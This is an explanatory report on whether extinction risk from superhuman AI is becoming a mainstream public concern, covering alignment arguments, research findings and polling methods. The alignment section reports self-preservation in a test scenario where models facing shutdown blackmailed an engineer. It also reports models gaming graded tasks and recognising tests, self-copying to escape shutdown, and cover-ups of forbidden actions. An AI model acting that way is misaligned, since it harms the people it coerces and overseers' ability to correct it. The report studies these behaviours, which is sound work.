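# Is the Risk of Catastrophe from Superhuman AI Becoming a Mainstream Public Concern? How to Judge It and What to Expect

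## What the warning says and who first gave it

Catastrophic risk from superhuman AI is the chance that an artificial intelligence more capable than people causes human extinction or a severe and permanent loss of human power. The warning is that developers may build something smarter than everyone alive before they know how to make it do what they want. This is narrower than "AI risk", a phrase people also use for many other fears, from lost jobs to fake videos. Researchers have discussed the idea since the 1960s, for most of that time among themselves, and it reached a mass audience in September 2026.

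### The terms

Superintelligence, or superhuman AI, means AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, so a program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has worked on the subject for two decades, gives the bleakest version of the warning. *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 introduction for general readers, defines superintelligence a little more strictly, as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones.

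Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers and users intend. A system that behaves well only most of the time, or only in most settings, is not aligned by this definition. Alignment difficulty means how hard it would be to align a superintelligence, along with the reasons people give for thinking it would be hard.

Loss of control is harm from an AI acting against human wishes, as when a system copies itself to outside computers to escape a shutdown. Misuse is when people use AI to harm others, such as a terrorist group getting help with a pathogen. The two need different remedies, because making AI perfectly obedient would end loss of control but might worsen misuse.

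The half-joking term p(doom) stands for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as extinction.

### Five propositions

The case for alignment difficulty comes down to five propositions. None of them requires an AI to be conscious or to hate anyone.

1. Engineers train modern AI; they do not write it line by line. They write a learning procedure, run it over enormous quantities of text and practice tasks, and end up with a network of billions of numerical settings that nobody chose. A gardener is in much the same position: she picks the seed, waters and prunes, and never decides where each cell goes. When such a system misbehaves, there is no faulty line to look up. Researchers in interpretability try to read the networks directly, and Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how a promising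 method of 2023 disappointed on real models within two years. The news in October 2026 was better. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that most neurons in large language models each stand for one central concept and its close relatives. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, called this solid work and denied that it brings alignment within reach. That seems right, because a list of what single neurons respond to is still a long way from a forecast of what the whole system will do.

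2. What a system learns to pursue can differ from what its makers intended. MIRI uses junk food as the illustration. Natural selection shaped human beings for one thing, leaving descendants, and what people got was a taste for sugar and fat. The taste served well enough until someone invented the doughnut. A small experiment makes the same point about AI. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical final training can come away with different values, depending on what documents they trained on beforehand. In the example that The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes, both models learned the same preferences about cheese (cream cheese yes, Brie no). One had earlier trained on texts that explained the preferences by pro-American values, the other on texts that explained them by affordability.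 The first then leaned pro-American on policy questions, and the second favoured accessible products in art and fashion. Nobody looking only at the cheese answers could have told the two apart.

3. Good behaviour in tests may not carry over to new situations. Drivers slow down for a speed camera, and the camera's records are a poor guide to how they drive on the next stretch of road. Developers cannot put a model in every situation it will meet, so they rely on samples, and capable models increasingly recognise when a situation is artificial. The gap between test and use does not always run in the feared direction. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the maker of ChatGPT reports that models with high rates of "metagaming", roughly playing to the test, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in use.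 Tests are informative, then, but a score on one is not a measurement of conduct elsewhere.

4. Many different goals give a reason to keep power and resources. A chess player would rather keep her queen, whatever her plan for the game. By the same logic, MIRI argues, a capable system with almost any long-term goal has grounds to avoid shutdown and to resist changes to the goal, with no survival instinct needed. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, seemed to catch this happening. In a fictional test scenario, models about to be shut down blackmailed an engineer over an affair, and some reasoned that a shutdown would stop them serving their assigned goal. The company's own later diagnosis weakens the example. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that the model had mostly treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and fallen back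 on how AIs behave in fiction. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. A model imitating a power-hungry machine could of course do the same damage as a real one, but the episode is poor evidence that power-seeking follows from goals as such.

5. People might get no chance to correct a mistake with a superintelligence. A firm can dismiss a bad bookkeeper. If it has given a new manager sole control of the bank account, the locks and the payroll, it needs his cooperation to get rid of him. Today's developers release a model, find its faults and retrain it. MIRI's worry is that some problems will not show up at all in weaker systems, so that developers must solve them on the "first critical try", against a system able to resist repair. The talk of extinction hangs on this proposition more than on any other. Without it, failed alignment is a very expensive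 product recall.

### Why some experts expect it to be easier

Many people who work on alignment accept much of this list and still think the problem is manageable. Their best argument is that language models start from a vast body of human writing, which gives them a grasp of human values. The leading systems of the 2010s learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. AlphaGo Zero, for example, mastered Go by playing against itself, and nobody could see how to teach such a system what people care about. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, a survey of expert opinion from early 2026, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso says that models now understand human values "fairly innately" because they learn from human text. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likewise holds that they inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations. If so, developers need to bring out and strengthen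 something already present, which is a much smaller job than building it from nothing.

MIRI answers that a system can give the right replies on an ethics test without having human values. That is true, but it shows only that a system could understand human values without holding them, not that it will. The human-text argument is a reason to think this outcome is less likely than it once seemed.

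The optimists also dispute the idea that there is only one critical try. Progress has come in many small steps, and Garriga-Alonso expects no single new model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, partly because each one takes so much capital to build. Developers can therefore fail often and learn. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, proposes that humans build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it, then hand over the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence. Parts of this plan already work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best of the agents' methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to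 eight hours each. However, all ten faults had public benchmarks, so an agent could see whether a fix had worked. A commenter on Leike's essay objected that human science corrects itself because different people make different mistakes, while a thousand copies of one model may all make the same one.

Leike does not claim that alignment is solved. In January 2026, he described current work as alignment "on easy mode" because people could still read and understand what the models produced. By December, Lindsey (2026) was reporting in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's newest model was much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a human to read.

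Experts disagree less about present systems than outsiders might expect. Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models are pretty well aligned, though he thinks the rest of the problem is unsolved. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes models becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the rising stakes. Experts disagree more about what happens once systems are smarter than their overseers, and their estimates of the risk vary widely. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not intervene. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has offered 10% within 20 years as a reasonable figure for governments and, on another occasion, more than 50% as his own view. According to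 Transformer, David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. Amodei's figure of 25% is for things going "really, really badly", which is not the same as extinction. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks serious effort and international coordination could reduce the risk from misalignment to 7%.

Greenblatt's number depends on what people do. Amodei now also describes the risk this way, and wrote in November 2026 that it can become very small if people make the right choices. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. A p(doom) is thus partly a forecast of what companies and governments will do, so two people can agree on every technical point and still give very different numbers.

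### Does alignment training carry over?

Researchers can now test one part of the dispute by training a model to behave well in one setting and seeing what it does in another.

Kutasov and colleagues first tried to reduce blackmail by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test, in each of which the AI declined to misbehave. The rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics, the rate dropped to about 3%, and with roughly three times as much data it dropped to about 1%. But this training did little to improve the model's results on a separate, broader audit. The researchers also trained the model on conversations less like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. This matched the best test result with one twenty-eighth of the text and improved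 the audit results too. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), mixed with stories of AIs behaving admirably, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Other teams found much the same. Li and colleagues first trained models on explanations of their intended values, and average misbehaviour in one open model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 54% to 7%. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that a small amount of training in traits such as truthfulness improved an OpenAI model on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone reduced cheating on tasks unrelated to health.

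Training a model to misbehave on one kind of task sometimes makes it misbehave more generally and sometimes doesn't, and nobody has a settled explanation of why. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* compares two studies with different results. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code, and it became nasty in general, even naming Hitler as its favourite historical figure. In August 2026 Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst practice tasks they could find, ones that rewarded cheating. It cheated eagerly on graded tasks but otherwise behaved like the ordinary model. For example, it refused to help with terrorism unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and put a grader in plain view.

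In December 2026, Lindsey gave a less optimistic assessment for Anthropic's interpretability team, writing that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The same update mentions real incidents, including cyber exploits against people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. This does not contradict the May results, because Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with older and smaller models, measured a finite set of failures, and themselves called the alignment of superintelligent models unsolved.

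The 2026 work refutes one strong form of pessimism, which held that training could never produce good behaviour outside a few narrow situations. Good behaviour sometimes carries over to situations very different from those in training. But developers mostly learn which training will carry over by trying it and checking the results, and trying it on a superintelligence is dangerous.

### From specialists to company leaders

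The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute that became MIRI, published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Sam Altman gave the warning on his blog in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the second of that year's two public letters, alongside Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Amodei called for a slowdown. Amodei published his second essay on the subject that November.

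## Deciding what counts as mainstream

The warnings of September 2026 reached an enormous audience, but people can hear a warning without agreeing with it. "Mainstream" can mean at least six things: most people have heard of the idea; they mention it unprompted; they tell pollsters they believe it; they rank it high against other problems; politicians and institutions treat it as a normal subject; or people understand it. An idea can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

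There is no official threshold for a mainstream concern, so any figure is a judgement. Climate change and nuclear war are useful checks because almost everybody would call them mainstream issues. A threshold they would not meet is too high for AI.

### Having heard of it

The first test is awareness, because people cannot worry about, vote on or understand a risk they have never heard of. The test is whether they have heard of the specific idea that AI could cause a catastrophe, so having heard of AI, or of job losses from AI, does not count.

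The claim that people have heard of the risk of catastrophe from superhuman AI fails if most of them say it is new to them after reading a plain one-sentence description. It also fails if nearly as many people say they have heard of a risk the pollster made up as say they have heard of this one.

YouGov (2026) found that only 77% of Americans correctly identify the United States as a country with nuclear weapons. Whether the rest erred from ignorance or haste, three quarters is a fair bar for public recognition of the idea that superhuman AI could cause a catastrophe. Surveys should ask whether people have ever heard of the idea, rather than how often they hear about it, because regular exposure fades even for established issues. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Yale and George Mason University, 2026) reports that 39% of Americans hear about global warming in the media at least once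 a month, down from a peak of 57% a few years earlier.

### Naming it unprompted

Asking people what could end humanity is a stricter test than asking whether they agree that AI could, because anyone who names AI must already have had the idea in mind. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked about 1,450 adults in Great Britain to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Climate change appeared on 58% of lists, nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction on 42%, pandemics on 37%, and asteroids and other cosmic events on 25%. AI appeared on 9%, about the same as natural disasters.

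A quarter seems the lowest defensible threshold. Most people know about asteroids from films but few worry about them, so a risk that cannot match asteroids is hardly a mainstream concern. A stricter judge could ask for 40%, roughly the level of nuclear war. A figure that stays in single digits would refute the claim, as would one that rises after a news story and falls back within a few months. However, a low figure does not prove that few people have thought of the risk, because Rethink Priorities suggests that some respondents may think of AI but leave it out for fear of looking silly.

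The press has limited power over people's opinions on a subject but a great deal over which subjects they have in mind, an effect called agenda-setting. The classic evidence comes from the 1968 presidential campaign, when McCombs and Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues, regardless of what the candidates were saying. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972) compared their answers with the content of nine newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts that served the town. The correlation between the media's emphasis on the main issues and the voters' was +0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match.

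McCombs and Shaw said that a correlation does not prove the effect. They compared a whole town with a whole body of news, and editors and voters may both have been reacting to the Vietnam War. Later studies mostly found weaker correlations, but still +0.5 or higher. If the theory is even roughly right, a month of headlines about AI can increase unprompted mentions without changing anyone's view of whether the danger is real.

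### Believing it when asked

Many people hold real views that don't readily come to mind. A direct question reveals those views, and the results are easy to compare because everyone answers the same question. But it also draws answers from people who have no view at all.

The political scientist Philip Converse made this argument in 1964. Researchers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected from coin flips. On one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electric power, the answers almost perfectly fit a simple model in which some people had a fixed opinion and everyone else answered at random. Converse estimated that less than a fifth of the electorate had real opinions on that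 question.

Converse tested whether bad questions explained the unstable answers. He picked out people who had shown concern about a topic unprompted elsewhere in the interview, and their answers to the standard questions were much steadier. Later scholars have judged voters less harshly, but pollsters still have to account for people who answer questions they have never thought about.

The effect can be large when few people hold the belief. Suppose that out of 100 people, 5 firmly expect AI to cause human extinction, 55 firmly do not, and 40 have never considered it and answer yes or no at random. About 25 people will say yes. If the pollster asks them again a few months later, only about 15 of those 25 will say yes again. Re-interviewing the same people is therefore the best way to find out whether a poll figure reflects real beliefs.

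Any comparison must also use similarly worded questions. For a question about extinction, the closest match is YouGov's finding that one quarter of Americans think it very or somewhat likely that climate change will cause human extinction. Other results on climate change and nuclear war are less suitable for that comparison. In April 2026, the Yale Program and the George Mason center found that 68% of Americans think global warming is happening and 66% are at least somewhat worried about it. In late 2025, YouGov found that 46% think the United States is likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years and 65% are concerned about experiencing one personally.

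Two thresholds are defensible, a quarter of people saying "extinction is likely" and somewhere above 60% saying "I am worried". Whichever is used should be met in at least two polls some months apart, because events change people's answers. YouGov found that the share of Britons who chose nuclear war as one of the most likely causes of human extinction rose from 43% to 61% after Russia invaded Ukraine. The first few percentage points in any such poll are also best ignored, since 3% of Americans picked a zombie apocalypse in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

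### Ranking it high

Governments act on a handful of problems at a time, and a worry that loses to every other worry is unlikely to change much. That is the argument for asking about priority. The awkward part is that the answer depends heavily on the form of the question, as *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2025) shows. In a single survey of 990 registered voters in November 2025:

- 59% preferred a candidate who supports action on global warming
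- 49% thought it should be a high or very high priority for the president and Congress
- 35% called it very important to their vote
- 1% chose it as their most important voting issue

At 35%, global warming ranked 24th out of 25 issues. That figure was an average of 61% among Democrats and 8% among Republicans, so an issue can be mainstream in one party and marginal in the other.

Nuclear war scored only somewhat higher during the Cold War. In a January 1986 Gallup poll, 11% of Americans named the threat of nuclear war and the arms race as the country's most pressing problem (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1986). *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies and found a wide gap between what people believed and how they lived. In a Pittsburgh survey, the average person saw a one-in-three chance of nuclear war in their lifetime.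 About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. Yet most people seldom worried about it, and they did not write letters, sign petitions or join groups. Fiske saw no sign that they expected their actions to make any difference.

So a low ranking is normal even for a catastrophic risk that people take seriously. AI risk would match climate change if a third of voters called it very important to their vote and 1% named it their top issue. If 10% named it their top issue, it would be near the level of the arms race in 1986. AI risk is not a high priority if voters stop treating it as important when they must choose between it and the cost of living.

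### Politicians treating it as normal

Politicians make laws and set budgets, and a committee or agency can outlast the news story that led to it. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, distinguishes an issue's salience among the public from its salience among policymakers, and the two can differ widely. For example, Republican senators proposed the Foreign Pollution Fee Act to charge importers for the carbon pollution from making their goods. The Yale Program and the George Mason center found that 2% of registered voters had heard even a moderate amount about it. After reading a short description, 78% supported it, though Converse would have doubted that all those answers reflected real opinions.

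The usual theory for this test is the Overton window. Joseph Overton developed the idea in the mid-1990s at the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, to explain to donors how research could influence policy. The Mackinac Center defines the window as the range of policies that a politician can support without jeopardising re-election. It moves as public attitudes change. The Mackinac Center (2025) gives the example of drunk driving, which Americans treated leniently until Mothers Against Drunk Driving, founded in 1980, spent decades campaigning for tougher laws. A proposal to weaken those laws would now be very unpopular.

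The Overton window covers policies, not topics, so a senator can safely call AI frightening while a ban on superintelligence remains unthinkable. The window's limits are also hard to locate in advance, since the clearest sign of them is a politician who backs a policy outside the window and loses.

Catastrophic risk from AI could reasonably be called a mainstream concern once politicians of both main parties have publicly backed a concrete measure against loss of control and kept their seats. Concern about nuclear war met this standard long ago, with treaties on testing and strategic arms. Statements that lead to no bills would be evidence that concern about AI is not yet mainstream, as would candidates dropping the subject when an election approaches.

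### Understanding it

People who fear something without knowing why it might happen can easily support a remedy that does nothing about it. Some evidence links knowledge to different policy views. *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* describes survey experiments in which the American public was more willing to support nuclear use than a sample of military officers and strategists. Members of the public who knew more about nuclear weapons, or cared more about the issue, answered more like the officers. They may also have differed from other people in other ways, so this does not show that teaching the public would change its mind.

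Understanding means being able to say why alignment might be hard. Someone who can explain the problem meets this standard even if they expect engineers to solve it. The threshold for the public should again be modest, given how people do on established issues. The Yale Program and the George Mason center found that, after decades of coverage, 59% of Americans say global warming is mostly human-caused. YouGov found that only 39% identify the United Kingdom as a nuclear power, and 33% identify France as one. A fair threshold would therefore be half the public picking a correct reason from a short list. Giving a reason in one's own words is harder, so a fifth of the public doing so would be respectable. If most worried people say they are worried because machines will come to hate us, the public doesn't meet the standard for understanding.

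### One respondent, six results

Denise is an invented respondent, a 52-year-old dental receptionist in Ohio. In November 2026 a pollster takes her through all six tests. The fifth is about her congressman, so the pollster asks her whether it would seem odd for him to campaign on the subject, which is the closest question she can answer.

| Test | Threshold for the country | Denise's answer | Aware? |
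|---|---|---|---|
| Heard of it | Three quarters recognise the idea | Remembers a news item about a researcher who quit | Yes |
| Names it unprompted | A quarter list AI as a cause of extinction | Nuclear war, climate change, "another virus" | No |
| Believes it when asked | A quarter think extinction likely | "Somewhat likely" | Yes |
| Ranks it high | A third call it very important to their vote | Not very important; prices and health care are | No |
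| Politicians treat it as normal | Both parties back a measure and keep their seats | Would not find it odd at all | Yes |
| Understands it | Half pick a correct reason from a list | Picks "AI will become conscious and resent us" | No |

Denise's answers are consistent. She has a vague but sincere impression that this could go badly, and she has more pressing concerns. A campaigner could cite one answer to count her as alarmed, and a sceptic could cite another to count her as indifferent. Many Americans resemble her in at least one respect. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that a quarter of registered voters think AI extinction is likely but do not rank AI among their top two issues. Denise may also have said "somewhat likely" at random, like the respondents Converse described, and the pollster would have to ask her again in the spring to find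 out.

### Sliding from one test to another

The most common mistake in arguments about public awareness is to give evidence for one of these meanings and draw a conclusion about another. Axios' *The AI twilight zone*, written in the week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, makes this mistake. It states that the previous 36 hours show how fast "politics and public opinion are moving", citing 142 million views on X and a string of alarmed statements from members of Congress. The statements are evidence about politics, but the views only loosely indicate whether people have heard of the warning, since a view can be someone scrolling past or the same person looking twice. The article cites no poll, so it gives no evidence that public opinion moved.

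Sceptics also confuse belief with priority when they argue that hardly anyone believes the warning about AI because hardly anyone names AI as their top issue. Only 1% of American voters name climate change as their top issue, but many more believe in it. The simplest way to avoid such mistakes is to replace "the public is worried" with the question asked, the country, the date and the percentage.

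## Measuring awareness and belief with surveys

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities and YouGov each asked Americans about extinction from AI, and the results ranged from 4% to 46% depending on the question. Rethink Priorities found that 4% considered AI the single most likely cause of human extinction, 9% thought it at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, and 22% said the same about the next fifty years. YouGov, which set no time limit, found that 44% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would end humanity and 46% were concerned about that possibility.

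The polls covered the same public in the same month, and their arithmetic was correct. Differences in the questions explain much of the apparent disagreement between polls on this subject, and some of the apparent change over time.

### Blanks and lists

An unprompted question lets respondents answer in their own words and doesn't mention AI. A prompted question names AI and asks for a reaction, or includes AI in a list. The results differ because it is easier to recognise something than to recall it, as when someone can't remember an actor's name but recognises it in the credits.

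Britain offers a fairly direct comparison. When Rethink Priorities gave Britons three blanks to fill in 2024, 9% wrote something about AI. The year before, YouGov had let Britons pick up to three threats from a list, and 17% picked robots or AI. Rethink Priorities points out that the list should have produced lower figures, because most people picked about two items from it, while nearly everyone filled all three blanks. Climate change did get a lower figure on the list, 38% against 58% in the blanks, but the figure for AI was nearly twice as high. So roughly half of the Britons who will choose AI from a list either don't think of it unprompted or think of it but don't mention it.

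Survey questions that name AI also pick up some of the random answers that Converse described, while open-ended questions miss people who know the warning about AI but have other dangers in mind.

### The Observatory's five readings

The main unprompted measure for the United States comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of threats to human survival. Since December 2022 it has asked Americans to list three events, from most to least probable, that they believe "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". It counts people as aware if their list includes AI or a similar term. It accepts "robots" and "computers" but not "technology". Its respondents are 300 adults fluent in English, recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies.

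| Wave | Share naming AI | Margin of error, assuming 300 people |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±3 points |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±4 |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4 |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±5 |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | ±5 |

The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* takes its title from the last row ("xrisk" means existential risk). No later wave had appeared by early December 2026, so the series has no autumn reading.

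The Observatory acknowledges that some participants don't take the questions seriously and that some contradict themselves, and it says the 34% is not, by itself, "a very meaningful number". "Aware" is also an odd word for what the question measures. A woman who follows AI news every day would count as unaware if she listed nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic because she thinks they are more likely.

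Readers raised this objection to the previous wave in the discussion under the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The Observatory replied that hardly anyone has three other serious worries about human extinction. It had also tried asking for probabilities, but many people gave a number, sometimes a high one, without seeing any danger from AI. The second point is a good one, but the first is hard to reconcile with the British data. Nearly all the British respondents could list three ways for humanity to end, though they may not seriously worry about them, and three answers are enough to leave no room for AI. Rethink Priorities noticed that voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, mentioned AI more than other voters did. It suspects this is partly because fewer of them wrote "climate change", which left space for another answer.

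### How much of the rise could be chance

The rise from 24% to 34% is probably real, though it could be small. With 300 people in each wave, the standard error of the difference is √(0.24 × 0.76/300 + 0.34 × 0.66/300), or 3.7 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 7.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 3 to 17 points and excludes zero. The rise over the whole series is much more certain, at 27 points with an interval of about 21 to 33.

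The Observatory also says that the curve is steepening. That claim needs stronger evidence because it compares two rises, each with its own error. The figure rose 9 points in the 20 months between April 2024 and December 2025, or 0.45 points a month. If the latest wave took place in August, the figure rose another 10 points in the next eight months, or 1.25 points a month. The difference between those rates is 0.8 points a month, with a standard error of about 0.56. That gives a z-score of about 1.4, and researchers normally want about 2 before they rule out chance. If awareness had been rising at a constant rate, chance would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about one time in seven.

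A straight line is a simpler fit. Rising a little over half a point a month, it comes within about three points of all five readings, which is inside each reading's margin of error. The Observatory acknowledges that the faster pace is speculative, but it put the steepening curve in its headline.

Larger samples would settle the matter fairly cheaply. Surveying 1,200 people would halve the margins.

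### Would a third of Americans really name AI?

The 34% figure exceeds the threshold of a quarter for unprompted awareness by more than the margin of error. But the formula above accounts only for random sampling error. It works only if the 300 people are representative of the country, and there are reasons to doubt that they are.

People who sign up for paid online studies spend a lot of time at computers, and people more familiar with AI tend to be more concerned about it. In YouGov's April 2023 survey, 63% of people who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Younger adults were also more concerned, at 60% of those under 30 compared with 30% of those 65 and over.

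A better-constructed sample also gave a lower figure. In August 2025 YouGov showed a list of eleven possible causes of extinction to 1,128 American citizens, selected and weighted to match the population, and only 16% put robots or AI among their three picks. Four months later the Observatory got 24% without a list. In Britain showing a list nearly doubled the figure for AI, so without one YouGov would probably have got well below 16%, and only 8% or 9% if the British ratio applied. It seems far more likely that the Observatory's respondents are unusual than that unprompted awareness nearly tripled in four months.

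The British result of 9% supports the same conclusion. It comes from Rethink Priorities, which had a much larger sample than the Observatory and weighted the answers by age, education, region, past vote and other traits. The Observatory had found 15% in the United States that April. Its early surveys give no sign that Americans are unusually interested in AI, which might otherwise explain the difference. In those surveys, 7% of Americans named AI, compared with 11% of Dutch respondents.

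So the trend is more reliable than the level, provided the respondents have been unusual in the same way each time. When someone mentions human extinction, many more Americans think of AI now than in 2022, but the share might still be below a quarter in a representative sample.

### The prompted questions side by side

Several polls in the spring of 2023 included direct questions about the danger. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported on one of them, though the 61% believed that AI could threaten civilization, and people might survive its collapse. YouGov (2023) asked a very large sample about the end of the human race.

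Among more recent polls, SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes one for Yahoo News, and Jain directed another for the magazine The Argument. Three others came after Coxon's resignation. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports one commissioned by Politico, an American political news outlet. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is from the Quinnipiac University Poll in Connecticut. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes the newest, a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post.

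| Date | Pollster and American sample | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | YouGov, 20,810 adults | How concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| 7–11 April 2023 | YouGov, 1,000 adult citizens | How likely AI was to end humanity, with no time limit | 44% at least somewhat likely |
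| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities, 2,444 adults | How likely AI was to cause extinction in 10 years, and in 50 | 9% and 22% at least moderately likely |
| October 2025 | YouGov for Yahoo News, via SmarterArticles, 1,770 adults | How likely AI was to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| 29 May–3 June 2026 | Jain for The Argument, 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
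| 13–15 September 2026 | Public First for Politico, via The Express Tribune, 2,064 adults | How great the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Released 30 September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll, adults | How concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| 9–13 October 2026 | Ipsos for ABC News and the Washington Post, via The Pulse of NH, 2,545 adults | How high the risk of human extinction was from the growth of AI, among several other risks | 33% high risk |

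Poor sampling can't explain this spread. Two of the autumn polls avoid the sampling problems of online panels that anyone can join. Ipsos used a panel whose members it recruits at random. Quinnipiac's interviewers normally dial random phone numbers, sometimes supplemented by text messages, according to its *Participant Privacy Notice*. The two polls came out about two weeks apart, and their results were 33% and 73%.

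### What the answers mean

Most of the gap between 73% and 33% comes from the difference between being concerned about something and expecting it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% has good reason to be very concerned, but wouldn't call extinction likely or the risk high. Several researchers who work on the problem hold roughly that view. Quinnipiac's wording also softens the claim twice, with "could" and "potentially", so strictly speaking anyone who doesn't rule the danger out has something to be concerned about.

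Rethink Priorities noted in 2023 that the word "concerned" is ambiguous in surveys. A respondent may take it to mean how probable the disaster is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. When Rethink Priorities asked separately about daily life, 72% of Americans said they worried little or not at all about the negative effects of AI. One participant in the forum discussion *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* suspected that people guess what the pollster is interested in and choose answers that send the signal they want to send, which probably raises reported concern slightly.

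The choice of which answers to add together matters almost as much. In Politico's poll, 17% of Americans called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, a Russian report on the same poll, adds that 15% saw a very small risk and 7% none. An editor could truthfully report that 17%, 37%, 63% or 78% of Americans see a risk that AI will destroy humanity. The Express Tribune reported "about two-thirds", rounding 63% up.

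The most useful of those sums is 37%, the share who saw a significant risk or near certainty. A month later, 33% told Ipsos that the risk of extinction was high. The two firms used different methods and scales, but their results are fairly close when only strong answers are compared. About a third of Americans say the danger is serious when a pollster asks about it.

Asking for a number doesn't remove the ambiguity. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, while the median was around 15%. Either figure accurately summarizes the answers. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, a study of reactions to the Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) 2023 extinction warning, cautions that such estimates may depend heavily on the question and response options.

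Time limits also have a large effect. The 44% who thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would end humanity were given no time limit, so they could have been thinking of an event centuries away. Rethink Priorities asked about the next 10 or 50 years, and also offered the answer "slightly likely", which suited people with mild doubts.

Some survey questions contain a condition. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that half of Americans think such AI is very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". An engineer who is relaxed about AI could agree, because proper safeguards are, more or less by definition, the ones that prevent significant harm.

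The gap between 53% in October 2025 and 27% the following June is harder to explain, because both are shares of people who called the outcome likely. "Destroy humanity" may suggest ruin as well as extinction. Registered voters are older than adults in general, and older people are less concerned. Neither difference seems enough to halve the figure. Still, it would be a mistake to conclude from these two results that fear of AI collapsed in early 2026.

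### YouGov's test of its own question

When YouGov published its first result in April 2023, critics on social media said the survey had led people to the answer. The question about the end of the human race came third, after respondents had considered whether AI would overtake human intelligence and read about an open letter in which technology leaders warned of "profound risks to society and humanity".

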